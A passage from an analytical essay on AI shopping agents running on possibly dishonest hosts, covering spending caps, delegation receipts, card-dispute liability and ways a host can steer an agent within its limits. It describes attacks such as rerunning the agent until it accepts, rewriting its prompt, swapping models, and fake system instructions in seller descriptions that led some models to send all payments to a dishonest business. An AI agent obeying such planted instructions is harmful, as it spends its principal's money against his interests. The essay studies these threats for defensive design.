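Supporters of the fourth view expect some cheating to get past any defence. For example, a host may run the agent several times and choose which run to show the bank. They try to keep the loss from any one bad purchase small, have evidence of who caused it, and make sure the traveller can get his money back.

The main argument for this view is that it doesn't depend on knowing how the host cheats. If the agent carries $400 and has access to nothing else, the traveller loses at most $400, whether the host steals a key, rewrites a prompt or exploits a flaw in an enclave.

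Tracing also lets people avoid hosts that have cheated before. Claessens and colleagues cite a 1996 argument by Rasmusson and Jansson that reputation, which they call "soft security", is more robust than technical barriers, because attackers can often bypass those. But reputation depends on reliable identities, since a host that can return under a new name has little reason to protect its old one.

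### A purse that holds only what the agent may lose

Claessens and colleagues think electronic cash makes it easy to give an agent a small purse. In a typical scheme, a coin is a serial number signed by the bank, and the bank pays whoever presents it first. The traveller might load eight $50 coins into his agent. The host can copy the coins or run the agent again, but the bank redeems each coin only once, so the total spent can't exceed $400 even if no merchant checks any limits.

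Most agents today use a credential that draws on a larger account. Visa issues a token, a substitute card number, for one specific agent. The user can set dollar limits and merchant categories in advance, and PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that these settings load directly into Visa's network, outside the host's control. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a narrower token in the Agentic Commerce Protocol from Stripe and OpenAI. That token works only for one merchant and one basket total.

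The purse is not always the better choice, because stolen coins are usually gone for good, whereas a cardholder can dispute a payment. Suppose a dishonest host takes everything it can reach, and the traveller has a probability *r* of recovering a stolen card payment in full. (The amounts are illustrative.)

| What the agent carries | Expected loss to a dishonest host | When the $400 purse is better |
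|---|---|---|
| $400 in electronic coins | $400 | |
| Credential for a $10,000 account, with no limit | $10,000 × (1 − *r*) | If *r* is below 96% |
| Same credential, with an enforced $500 limit | $500 × (1 − *r*) | If *r* is below 20% |

The purse is much safer than an unlimited credential, but a credential with a limit may be better than a purse if the limit is enforced on the total of all payments. A prepaid card is a compromise, because its balance caps the loss and payments still go through a network with a dispute procedure. Visa accepts prepaid cards in its agent programme.

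A purse also has to be the right size. The traveller's agent can't buy United's $320 ticket with a $300 purse, but with a $1,000 purse it can lose the full $1,000. The purse does not limit what the money buys, so a host can take all of it without providing a ticket.

The same idea can limit how many signatures an agent obtains. Asokan, Tsudik and Waidner proposed in 1997 that a server sign on the user's behalf, using a chain of hashes to count the requests. The user picks a secret number, hashes it repeatedly and registers the last result. Each request must then reveal the previous link, which anyone can check by hashing it but nobody else can work out in advance. Claessens and colleagues suggest giving an agent only a few links, so that a thief who steals three can obtain only three signatures. If the host secretly uses a link, the server detects this when the agent or the traveller next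 asks for a signature with the same link.

### Signed bids and planted offers

If flybynight.com charges more than it quoted, a signed bid that states the full price settles the dispute. The bid must also state the flight, the request it answers and when it expires, or the airline could claim that the quote was for another day.

United's signed bid is also useful evidence. If the traveller receives it along with an order for flybynight.com's $480 seat, he can show that a cheaper offer existed. He also needs a trace of the execution to show that the agent saw the bid or why it passed it over.

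A host might remove United's bid before the traveller sees it. Claessens and colleagues describe a trick, proposed by Meadows in 1997, for detecting such interference. The owner plants dummy data that an honest host would have no reason to change. For example, the traveller's agent could carry a $310 offer from a fictitious airline. If the offer comes back altered or missing, somebody has tampered with the list. An intact offer is weaker evidence that nobody has, since a host that recognises the dummy will leave it alone.

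### The principal who blames the host

The principal may also cheat. With a delegation certificate, the traveller can keep a copy of the agent's private key. He could sign an order for a $480 ticket at home, then tell the bank that flybynight.com must have stolen the key, because the signature would be identical whoever signed the order.

To deal with this, Borselius and colleagues suggest that the host add the time and its own signature to every commitment the agent makes there. The bank can then refuse any order that lacks a host's countersignature, which the traveller can't forge. If the airline has countersigned the order, it can't claim that it never handled it. Borselius and colleagues say this greatly reduces the threat of a principal falsely blaming the host.

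The countersignature doesn't show that the agent chose the ticket. Flybynight.com can copy the agent's key, write its own order and sign it twice, once as the agent and once as the host. It can also give a false time, for instance to make an order seem to come before the agent's certificate expired. Borselius and colleagues mention an independent timestamping service as the standard way to date a signature, which is safer when the host is a suspect.

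In 2001, Kim and others went further and proposed penalising a host that signs more than once. In their "one-time proxy signature", the host signs with a key derived partly from the traveller's authorisation, and signing a second message exposes the host's private keys.

A simplified version shows how signing twice can reveal a key. Let *x* be the host's private key, *r* a secret number fixed in advance, and *e* a number computed from the message. The signature is

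*s* = *r* + *ex*

One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, *r* and *x*, so nobody can solve it. If *r* = 5 and *x* = 3, a message with *e* = 2 gives *s* = 11. A second message with *e* = 4 gives *s* = 17. Anyone who has both can subtract them and calculate *x* = (17 − 11) / (4 − 2) = 3. (Real schemes use remainders and huge numbers, so that a single signature reveals nothing useful.)

The penalty works only if somebody sees both signatures. If flybynight.com sends one signed order to a bank and another to a car-hire firm, its key stays secret unless the two companies compare records.

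### Receipts logged before the agent runs

Sometimes the dispute is about what the principal allowed. The traveller remembers approving purchases from United and Delta, but the company that runs his agent insists that he also approved flybynight.com. The company's own records are often the only evidence.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the user sign a "delegation receipt" and publish it before the agent starts. Like Kroehl's envelope, this is an individual's Internet-Draft and not a standard. Nelson uses "operator" for the developer or organisation that builds and deploys the agent. On an untrusted host, the operator may be the party under suspicion. The procedure has six steps.

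1. The operator shows the user its instructions for the agent, along with proposed limits and a period of validity.
2. The user reviews them.
3. The user signs the receipt with his own private key.
4. Someone submits the receipt to an append-only log, a record that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.
5. The log returns a timestamp and a proof that it contains the receipt.
6. The agent may start only after this proof arrives.

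The receipt lists permitted actions, prohibitions that the operator cannot override, start and end times, and a hash of the operator's instructions. It can also include a measurement of the model, so that a later substitution can be detected. The agent logs each action in a signed entry containing the action's type, its destination, a hash of its content and a hash of the previous entry. Deleting or inserting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The agent also logs refused requests, because a sudden run of them may indicate an attack.

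The main claim in the drafts became weaker within a month. Version 08, dated 19 May 2026, states that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party". In version 09, also from May, Nelson claims only that it "reduces reliance on the operator as a trusted intermediary", and version 10, dated 13 June, keeps that wording.

A valid receipt is good evidence of what the holder of the user's key signed and when, so neither side can later invent different limits, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent did. In version 10, Nelson acknowledges that a compromised agent runtime could ask for a check, receive approval and then ignore the limits. The full design therefore adds an enclave and a control in the operating system's kernel that blocks forbidden actions.

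All three versions still claim that the public log can prove any departure from the operator's instructions "without additional trust assumptions". That seems too strong, because software on the host computes the hash of the instructions in use. A dishonest host could hash the instructions that the user approved but give the model different ones, and the log would show no mismatch. The log also needs outside monitoring because, as Nelson notes, chaining the entries does not by itself reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log or shown different versions of it to different people.

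The user can revoke a receipt by signing a notice and adding it to the log. Anything the agent did before the notice's timestamp remains valid. Version 10 recommends that the notice reach all active verifiers within 60 seconds, which may be long enough for a program to place several orders.

### Time to cancel

Revocation is more useful if money moves slowly. With delayed settlement, the bank accepts an order now but pays later. A cancellation window lets the buyer withdraw during the delay. With escrow, a third party holds the money until the window closes or the seller meets a condition. All three need a clock that the host doesn't control, and a notice that reaches the principal without passing through the host.

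The timeline below combines a 24-hour window and escrow with an ordinary card dispute. The purchase and the window are invented, but the dispute periods are Visa's standard ones, according to SeamlessChex's *Visa Chargeback Rules*.

| Time | What happens | What the traveller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | He signs a $500 limit and goes offline | Revoke it when he is next online |
| Monday, 14:00 | The host makes the agent buy flybynight.com's $480 seat; the bank puts the money in escrow and notifies his phone directly | Cancel |
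| Monday, 20:00 | He comes online, reads the notice and finds United's fare of $320 | Cancel and buy from United |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The window closes, and the bank pays the airline | Dispute the payment |
| Day 120 | The standard period for filing a dispute ends | Nothing, if he has not filed |
| Day 150 | The merchant's 30 days to answer a dispute filed on day 120 end | Wait for a decision |

He can cancel on Monday evening without proving that anyone cheated, whereas on Wednesday he would need grounds for a dispute. But the window helps only if he sees the notice in time, and he would miss it on a three-day walk with no signal.

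The last two rows also matter for record keeping. TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec* reports that Visa requires order confirmations for agent purchases to be available for at least 120 days. If a company deletes them on day 121, they may be gone before the merchant answers a dispute filed at the deadline.

Sellers have reasons to resist long cancellation windows. An airline that holds a seat for 24 hours may lose another buyer, and a traveller could book five flights and cancel four. Shorter windows for goods that sell out quickly, or a small cancellation fee, would reduce these losses but also protect the principal less.

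### What nobody can undo

Some commitments cannot be reversed. If the agent discloses the traveller's passport number or his $500 ceiling, the host still has it after the traveller revokes the agent's authority. If the agent sends an email accepting a contract, the traveller can send a correction, but the recipient has already read the first message and may have acted on it.

Some payments are also final. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. An x402 payment settles at once, and neither the payer nor an intermediary has a right to reverse it. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind transfers, but most currently do so only when a court or government asks, so a buyer who has overpaid for a ticket is unlikely to get their help.

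The principal can't count on recovering a final payment, so it has to rely mainly on the cap to limit losses. A small purse works well for these payments. Passport numbers and emails can't be rationed in the same way, so the principal has to keep the data away from the host or approve each message before it goes out.

### Who bears the loss today

When an agent makes a purchase within its authority, the principal currently tends to bear the loss. Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* reports that the rules require the cardholder's consent, an identity check, instructions defined by the cardholder and an expiry date the cardholder can see, and that they hold the cardholder responsible for the agent's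 purchase as if the cardholder had made it.

Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) appears to contradict this, because it reports that Visa's zero-liability guarantee covers purchases by agents. The two accounts are consistent if the guarantee applies only to purchases the cardholder never delegated. Evidora says the decision now depends on whether the cardholder delegated the purchase, when, and with what scope.

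On that reading, a traveller whose agent bought the wrong ticket has a weak case. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* describes an agent that books the wrong flight under the instruction "under $500 at travel merchants". The account is valid, the purchase is within the limit and the merchant makes no mistake. Visa's public dispute categories have no code for this, so the cardholder would have to file it as ordinary card-not-present fraud.

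FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, so who pays for a loss there depends on rules written for other situations. Mastercard has announced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of the consumer's identity, instructions and purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. This record would supply evidence but would not by itself decide who pays. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses between merchants, card issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved, except in cases of plain fraud.

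In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers, but not companies, when they make electronic transfers from their accounts, including debit card payments. A separate rule covers credit cards. Section 1005.2(m) defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer started without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit.

The official interpretation adds that if a consumer gives someone the means of access and permission to make transfers, transfers that exceed the permission still count as authorised. Under the regulation, the consumer's liability for later transfers ends once he tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. *Regulation and Compliance*, an overview of the rules for agent payments, concludes that the interpretation already covers software agents, so the consumer bears the loss when an agent exceeds its permission.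 FBT Gibbons is more cautious about applying the rule to AI agents and notes that no regulator has yet addressed the gap.

A dishonest host is a harder case because the traveller may have given authority to the agent but not to the machine's owner. The table applies the definition to three cases, based on an interpretation of the text that is not settled law.

| What happened | How the definition seems to apply | Who probably bears the loss |
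|---|---|---|
| The host steers the agent to a $480 ticket within the limit | The agent had authority, and the traveller received a ticket | The traveller |
| The agent misreads its instructions and spends $900 | The agent exceeded its authority, which still counts as authorised | The traveller |
| The host copies the debit credential and buys something for itself | The host never had authority, and the traveller received nothing | The bank, if the facts are clear |

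In the third case, the facts may well be unclear. The bank sees a payment made with the credential the traveller gave his agent, and the payment would look the same if the agent had made a mistake. A host's countersignature or an execution trace could help distinguish theft from a mistake, but a host that steals a credential has a strong reason to leave neither.

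## What a host can do without breaking any limit

If a host gets the agent to buy a poor ticket within the traveller's limits, the traveller will probably have to pay for it. He therefore needs to know how large such a loss can be, which is the first question the four views disagree on. People who rely on signed limits can argue that the loss is tolerable because the traveller chose the $500 limit himself. People who favour enclaves can reply that a host has little reason to break a limit if it can make good money without doing so. A custodian doesn't settle whether the loss is tolerable, because it pays for whatever the traveller approves. Anyone who wants to cap losses still has to decide how low the cap should be.

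A host steers within limits when it chooses a permitted commitment that is worse for the principal than other permitted ones. The relying party's checks all succeed because the host hasn't forged a signature or exceeded a price limit.

### Measuring the loss

For a single purchase, let *b* be the value to the traveller of the best commitment available to him, and *w* the value of the worst one that the relying party would accept, both after subtracting the price. The most he can lose is *b* − *w*. If the relying parties would accept *n* purchases, the worst-case loss is

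*L* = (*b*₁ − *w*₁) + (*b*₂ − *w*₂) + … + (*b*ₙ − *w*ₙ)

"Available" covers everything he could have bought at the time, whether or not his agent heard of it. Otherwise a host could reduce the measured loss by hiding United's offer. Buying nothing is also always available, and its value depends on what he already has.

Suppose the trip is worth $700 to the traveller. United's $320 fare leaves him $380 better off, so *b* = 380. If flybynight.com sells him an equally good seat for $499, he is $201 better off, and the loss is 380 − 201 = $179. The $700 cancels out when the seats are equally good, so he can calculate the loss without knowing what the trip is worth to him.

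The value of the trip does matter if the host buys a ticket he can't use. If his limits name the two cities and the maximum price but not the date, the host could buy a seat on a day when he can't travel. He would lose the whole $499, and if he noticed too late to buy United's seat as well, he would also lose the trip.

Once the principal has a ticket, his agent's best choice is to buy nothing more, so a duplicate at $499 adds $499 to his loss.

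| What the host brings about | Traveller's loss |
|---|---|
| A $499 seat as good as United's | $179 |
| No ticket at all, so he misses the trip | $380 |
| A worthless $499 ticket, but he buys United's seat in time | $499 |
| A $499 seat and then a duplicate at the same price | $678 |
| A worthless $499 ticket, and he misses the trip | $879 |

These are the worst cases for the traveller, but they are often not the most profitable ones for the host. Flybynight.com would take $499 for a useless ticket, but the traveller would probably complain. A $480 seat on a real flight gives him little to complain about, and he may never learn that he could have paid $320. An airline that wants to stay in business would probably prefer many small overcharges to one large fraud.

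### Threats to a trading agent

In 2001, Borselius and colleagues listed eight threats to an agent that shops for its owner. Signed bids protect against a seller raising its price after the sale, and a small purse limits the theft of electronic cash. A host can carry out the other six threats, at least in part, without breaking a limit.

Two of the six involve hiding or delaying offers. The host can change the agent's route so that it never reaches a competitor, or stop the agent altogether. Offers the agent has already collected are harder to remove. Claessens and colleagues describe a property called truncation resilience, which Karjoth and others defined in 1998. It means that an attacker can cut off the end of a chain of offers only with the help of one of the hosts in it. Suppose the agent visits Delta, then United, then flybynight.com. Flybynight.com can keep the agent from reaching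 a fourth airline, but it can't drop United's offer without leaving a visible gap, because Delta's signed entry names United as the next stop. To hide the gap, it would need Delta to collude and sign a new entry that names a different next stop.

A modern agent usually stays on one machine and contacts the airlines over the internet, so the host can hide United's offer by cutting the connection to United. To the agent, this looks like an ordinary site failure. The host can get the same result by pausing the agent until the offer expires, for example for eleven minutes if United's quote is valid for ten.

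The next two threats depend on what the host knows. A host that learns the traveller's ceiling, whether by reading it or by the halving search, can price its seat just below that ceiling. Borselius and colleagues point out that an agent working from one designated machine might hide the ceiling from the merchants it contacts, provided the machine's operator doesn't collude with any of them. An agent that runs on the merchants' own servers can't hide it from them.

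The host can also read competing offers and undercut the best one. Borselius and colleagues observe that a buyer might welcome this, since a $319 seat is cheaper than United's at $320. But if flybynight.com would have bid $280 without seeing the other offers, reading them has cost the traveller $39. Airlines that expect to be undercut also have less reason to quote a low price.

Changing the requirements is a separate threat. Borselius and colleagues give the examples of removing a constraint and adding a requirement to buy from a particular host. A signature on the limits prevents the host from loosening them, but the host can still add conditions to the agent's instructions. Suppose it adds "must leave between 14:00 and 14:30", and only flybynight.com has a flight at that time. The purchase satisfies all of the traveller's signed limits, so the bank sees nothing wrong. Much of what the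 traveller wants may not be in the signed limits at all. A preference for a short stopover, or a willingness to pay a little more for a morning flight, is more likely to be in the agent's prompt, where the host can change it freely.

The host can make the agent commit to purchases the traveller does not want, including a second ticket when he wanted only one. Borselius and colleagues acknowledge that a signing function restricted to the traveller's conditions still allows this. To prevent it, relying parties would have to enforce single use, which raises other problems.

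### What a language model adds

A shopping program of 2001 typically followed a fixed rule, so the same offers led to the same choice every time. To change the choice, a host had to falsify the offers or alter the program. With an AI agent, a host can do this more easily by adding a sentence to the prompt, sending the request to a weaker model, or listing the offers in an order that favours the host's own.

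It can also leave everything as it is and run the agent again. If the agent agrees to the host's offer with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it agrees at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Even if an agent accepts the $480 seat only 2% of the time, a host that runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one acceptance, because the chance of getting none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

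| Chance of agreeing on one run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

On average, the host needs 50 runs to get an acceptance from the agent that accepts 2% of the time. If a run costs two cents, the host pays an average of one dollar to sell a $480 ticket. Some models can be set to give nearly the same answer each time, which makes repetition less useful. The host can then make a trivial change on each run, such as reordering the offers or rewording a description.

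A host can also raise the price by rerunning an agent that bargains. Suppose the final price is equally likely to be anywhere from $320 to $480. A single negotiation costs the traveller $400 on average. If the host runs nine negotiations and keeps only the most expensive result, the average rises to $464, even though the agent bargains as well as before.

### Changing the prompt or the model

Among recent experiments on how easily someone can steer an AI buyer, the one closest to a hostile host changes the system prompt, the text in which an operator tells the model how to behave. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and others in which the system prompt gently favours a sponsored flight that costs about twice as much as the alternative. On average, ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) recommended the sponsored flight 46.9%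 of the time, and two older OpenAI models recommended it 53.0% of the time.

They also found a simple defence. When the user's own message first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%. This is a useful precaution against a biased assistant, but it doesn't protect the traveller from a host that can delete the request before the model sees it. Even if the host leaves the request in place, a model that gives in 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs. (The 1.0% is an average, so some of the models may never give in.)

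The rates are approximate. Maier and colleagues found three hidden mistakes in their own test software, each of which had shifted a result by tens of percentage points. A flight at twice United's price would cost $640, and the bank would refuse it under the traveller's $500 limit. The experiment doesn't show how often the models would recommend a $480 flight, although a smaller premium should be easier for them to justify.

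A host can also replace the model. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests 18 models on running a simulated online business and bargaining with its suppliers. It scores each model by the share of the bargaining range it keeps, and accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 the lowest, 0.596. If the range were $200 wide, replacing the best model with the worst would cost the buyer about $43 per deal. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, so an agent might refuse a bad offer, but a host has little reason to expect it.

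The gap was wider in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), where the buyers faced GPT-5.4 as the seller. A small model, Qwen3-30B, captured 41% of the available surplus after being trained to bargain, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer captured 18%. Without that training, the small model exceeded its budget in 32% of negotiations. A bank that checks the limit would catch the overspending, but it could not tell that a buyer got 18% of the surplus when it could have had 41%.

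People may not notice when a weaker model negotiates for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers in a week-long classified-ads market for employees at the company's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part, each with a $100 budget. Those with stronger models got better prices, and those with weaker ones didn't know they were losing out. A host that secretly uses a cheaper model would benefit from the same ignorance and save on computing costs.

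### Changing the order and timing of offers

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what influences an AI agent's choice. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, such as toothpaste or washing machines, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because the changes were random, any consistent effect on the agent's choices must have come from them, not from the products' quality.

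They then fitted a formula in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. A seller that moves from the bottom row to the top can therefore multiply its price by

e^(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.13

without becoming any less appealing to the agent. The table gives the price increase that would cancel out each change.

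| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From bottom row to top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | About 33% | 67% | About 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

A host can make all of these changes by rewriting the page before the agent reads it. The largest figures need some caution, because Allouah and colleagues tested only fairly small price changes and inferred the effect of a doubled price from the fitted formula.

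Telling the agent to ignore position did little to reduce its position bias, which also persisted when the agent received a plain text list instead of a web page. The bias varied between models, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller might struggle to keep up with such changes, but a host can test each arrangement on the agent it is running.

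The timing of an offer may matter even more than its position in a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents find restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The strongest models showed little preference for businesses near the top of the search results. But every model chose the first proposal to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. An agent loses no money by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these rates measure how exposed the agents are to delay, not how much money they lose. A host that controls the network could exploit this by delaying United's reply by a few seconds.

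The team also found that giving agents more options can make the outcome worse. They measured each customer's welfare as the value of getting what the customer wanted, minus the price, which is similar to how *b* and *w* work above. When they gave the agents 100 search results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A host could therefore bury United's offer among dozens of poor ones. The interference would be hard to prove because the agent's records would show that it had received the offer.

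### Changing the wording

Sellers can influence an agent with a single sentence. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sales phrase to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That price increase is the phrase's "price-equivalent". They ran 113,472 trials with seven models, using headphones and coffee machines, and alternated which product came first so that position would not distort the result.

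| Phrase (headphones) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% |

The last row is striking because its two phrases state the same fact. If the figure for GPT-4o carried over to air fares, a seat worth $320 could still compete when priced at about $391. However, Buecheler and colleagues did not test travel, and they advise against relying on the exact percentages because these shifted by up to eight points when they reworded the task.

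They also found a much weaker position effect than Allouah and colleagues did. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the models that respond strongly to price, though it was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two small models. The difference in design probably explains much of this gap, since position has less influence when two products differ only in price and the cheaper one is the obvious choice than when eight products differ in price, rating and reviews. If so, a host can steer an agent's choice most when offers are hard to compare, as air fares with different stops, baggage rules and departure times often are.

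False claims can influence an agent more than true ones, but their effect depends heavily on the model. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses invent awards and reviews, warn of food poisoning at competitors, or insert fake system instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while the fake instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business.

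The host may also try to persuade the traveller. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and others in which 2,012 people chose an eBook. An AI assistant that promoted randomly selected titles got many more people to choose them than ordinary placement in search results did. When the researchers later offered participants a dollar for their book, they found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued their books less, so the harm is uncertain. Still, a traveller who discusses his options with an assistant on flybynight.com's machine may have decided before the approval request reaches his phone.

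### Why these experiments understate the host's power

Most of these experiments test a dishonest seller or an unhelpful page design. The seller can write its own description but can't delete a competitor's, and the page can reorder the offers but can't change the agent's instructions. They don't test what happens when someone rewrites the agent's memory, cuts its connection to United, or runs it 100 times and keeps the worst result. A host can do all of this, as well as anything the seller can do.

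The measured effects may shrink with newer models. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance suggests that newer ones can be much harder to manipulate. On an honest machine, a better model can reduce what sellers take from a traveller. It helps much less on a hostile machine, because the host can swap in a model that is easier to manipulate unless something forces it to use the better one.

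### Sealed bids

One remedy is to hide competing offers from the host. Each airline signs its bid, encrypts it for the traveller's phone or a neutral server, and hands it to the agent. When the agent brings United's bid to Flybynight.com, the host can't read it and so can't price its own seat a dollar lower. If the traveller's price ceiling also stays on the phone, Flybynight.com has to choose a price without knowing the ceiling or United's bid.

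The host can still replace an encrypted bid with random characters. Borselius and colleagues point out that the host can't tell which bids beat its own, so to remove only those, it would have to collect the same quotes itself, perhaps by sending out a copy of the agent. It could also destroy every competing bid, but the phone would detect that no other airline had answered.

Borselius and colleagues explain that if the bids are binding and a neutral party compares them, a dishonest seller can win only by bidding the lowest price, and must then either honour that price or break its signed promise. If it honours a bid of $310, the traveller gets a cheap ticket and has no reason to object to the seller.

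Airlines can also seal their bids without encryption. Each publishes a hash of its price combined with a long random number, then reveals the price and the number after a deadline. Without the random number, anyone could hash every price from $1 to $1,000 and look for a match. But Flybynight.com could publish 20 hashes for prices from $300 to $490, wait for the others to reveal their prices, and then reveal only the one that suits it best. The rules would therefore have to limit each seller to one bid, and the host must not control the deadline or the record of who bid.

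Sealed bids protect the traveller from a host that learns too much, but they do little to stop a host from hiding offers and nothing to prevent duplicate purchases. They also require someone other than the host to open the bids and make the choice, so the agent can't make the final decision on flybynight.com's machine.

### Offers gathered by independent routes

To deal with hidden offers, the traveller can collect quotes by routes that the host doesn't control. The 1999 design sends a separate agent to each merchant. Borselius and colleagues suggest a single agent that returns home after every visit. They add that using separate agents makes encrypting the bids largely unnecessary, as long as the agents themselves travel in encrypted form.

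Today, the traveller's phone could request a quote directly from United. If the host then proposes a $480 seat, the phone can show United's $320 fare next to it. One independent quote is enough to reveal a large overcharge, so the traveller doesn't have to trust the host's claim that it searched thoroughly.

Overlapping routes can also help to identify a dishonest host. If two agents on different machines contact United at about the same time and only one gets an answer, the traveller has reason to suspect the machine running the agent that got none. One failure is weak evidence, since connections do fail, but the evidence is stronger if a host's agents repeatedly can't reach the cheapest airline.

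The quotes have to be comparable and current. An airline may quote different fares to different customers, and a seat that cost $320 at noon may cost $360 by evening. An independent quote is most useful if United signs it and promises to hold the price until the agent can buy.

### A cap tied to an independent price

The traveller's $500 limit leaves the host so much room because he set it before he knew what a ticket would cost. A relying party could instead compare the fare with an independent, signed price for the same journey. If *R* is that reference price and *m* the permitted margin, the rule is

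fare ≤ (1 + *m*) × *R*

With a $330 reference fare and a 5% margin, the highest acceptable fare is $346.50. United's seat costs $320, so the traveller can overpay by at most $26.50, compared with $179 for the $499 ticket. Even if Flybynight.com knows the rule and charges the maximum, it gains very little.

| Margin over $330 | Highest acceptable fare | Worst overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $330.00 | $10.00 |
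| 5% | $346.50 | $26.50 |
| 10% | $363.00 | $43.00 |
| 25% | $412.50 | $92.50 |

A narrow margin makes the agent more likely to return without a ticket. If the cheapest fare rises to $350 after the reference is signed, a 5% margin rules out every seat. If fares fall to $280, the host can overcharge by up to $66.50 under the old reference, and it can wait for such a fall. The reference therefore needs a short expiry time, which the relying party must check against its own clock.

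The host must not be able to influence the reference either. Suppose it comes from three signed quotes: $320 from United, $330 from Delta and $480 from flybynight.com. If the reference were their average, about $377, flybynight.com's inflated quote would raise the cap to $395.50. The median, or middle value, is $330, and it stays between the two honest quotes of $320 and $330 whatever flybynight.com quotes. With five quotes, the median stays within the range of the honest quotes even if two are dishonest.

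A traveller who is still online when the quotes arrive can work out the cap himself and sign a limit of $346. Any bank that checks a maximum price can enforce that limit, so he doesn't need a special rule. The rule is more useful when he signs on Monday and the agent buys on Thursday.

Reference prices work well for standard goods that many sellers offer. A firm whose agent hires a designer or settles a contract dispute has no comparable price to use, and a host can do much more damage there without exceeding any limit. Even for air travel, the rule limits the price but not the quality. If the agent pays $346.50 for a ticket on the wrong day, or for a duplicate, the traveller wastes all of it. With the cap in place, either one costs him much more than an inflated fare. Preventing them depends on how exactly his limits describe the ticket and whether anyone counts how many the agent buys.

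## Whether limits can be stated and enforced tightly enough

Tighter limits leave a host less room to steer the agent, but someone has to write them and someone outside the host has to check them. Supporters of the four views disagree about how far that is possible. Supporters of signed limits need both steps to work before the agent leaves. People who prefer a custodian doubt that anyone can describe a good purchase in advance, so they ask the principal about each one. People who prefer enclaves reply that a protected agent can apply preferences that no bank could check.

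### From a request to a set of limits

Suppose the traveller tells his agent: "Get me to Washington for Thursday's conference. Nothing too early, no awful layovers, and try to keep it under $500." The table restates this as tests a machine can apply.

| What he says | A limit a machine can check | What the limit loses |
|---|---|---|
| "To Washington" | Arrives at one of three named airports | The farthest one is fine at noon but not at midnight |
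| "For Thursday's conference" | Arrives on Wednesday before 22:00 | If the organisers move the conference, the old date still passes |
| "Nothing too early" | Departs after 08:00 | He would have preferred a direct flight at 07:50 to an 08:10 with a stop |
| "No awful layovers" | At most one stop, of no more than two hours | A stop of 1 hour 55 minutes passes even if a direct flight costs the same |
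| "Try to keep it under $500" | Total price of $500 or less | He might have paid $510 for a direct flight, and did not mean that $499 was fine when $320 was on offer |
| Nothing | One ticket, in his name | Anything else he forgot, such as a checked bag |

Price, recipient and expiry are easy to translate from an instruction into limits. "A suitable flight" is not, because suitability is a trade-off between several features and each limit tests only one. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes the translation as a function from a sentence to a set of constraints, each of which is true or false of the state after a transaction. Such constraints can exclude bad flights, but they cannot rank the rest.

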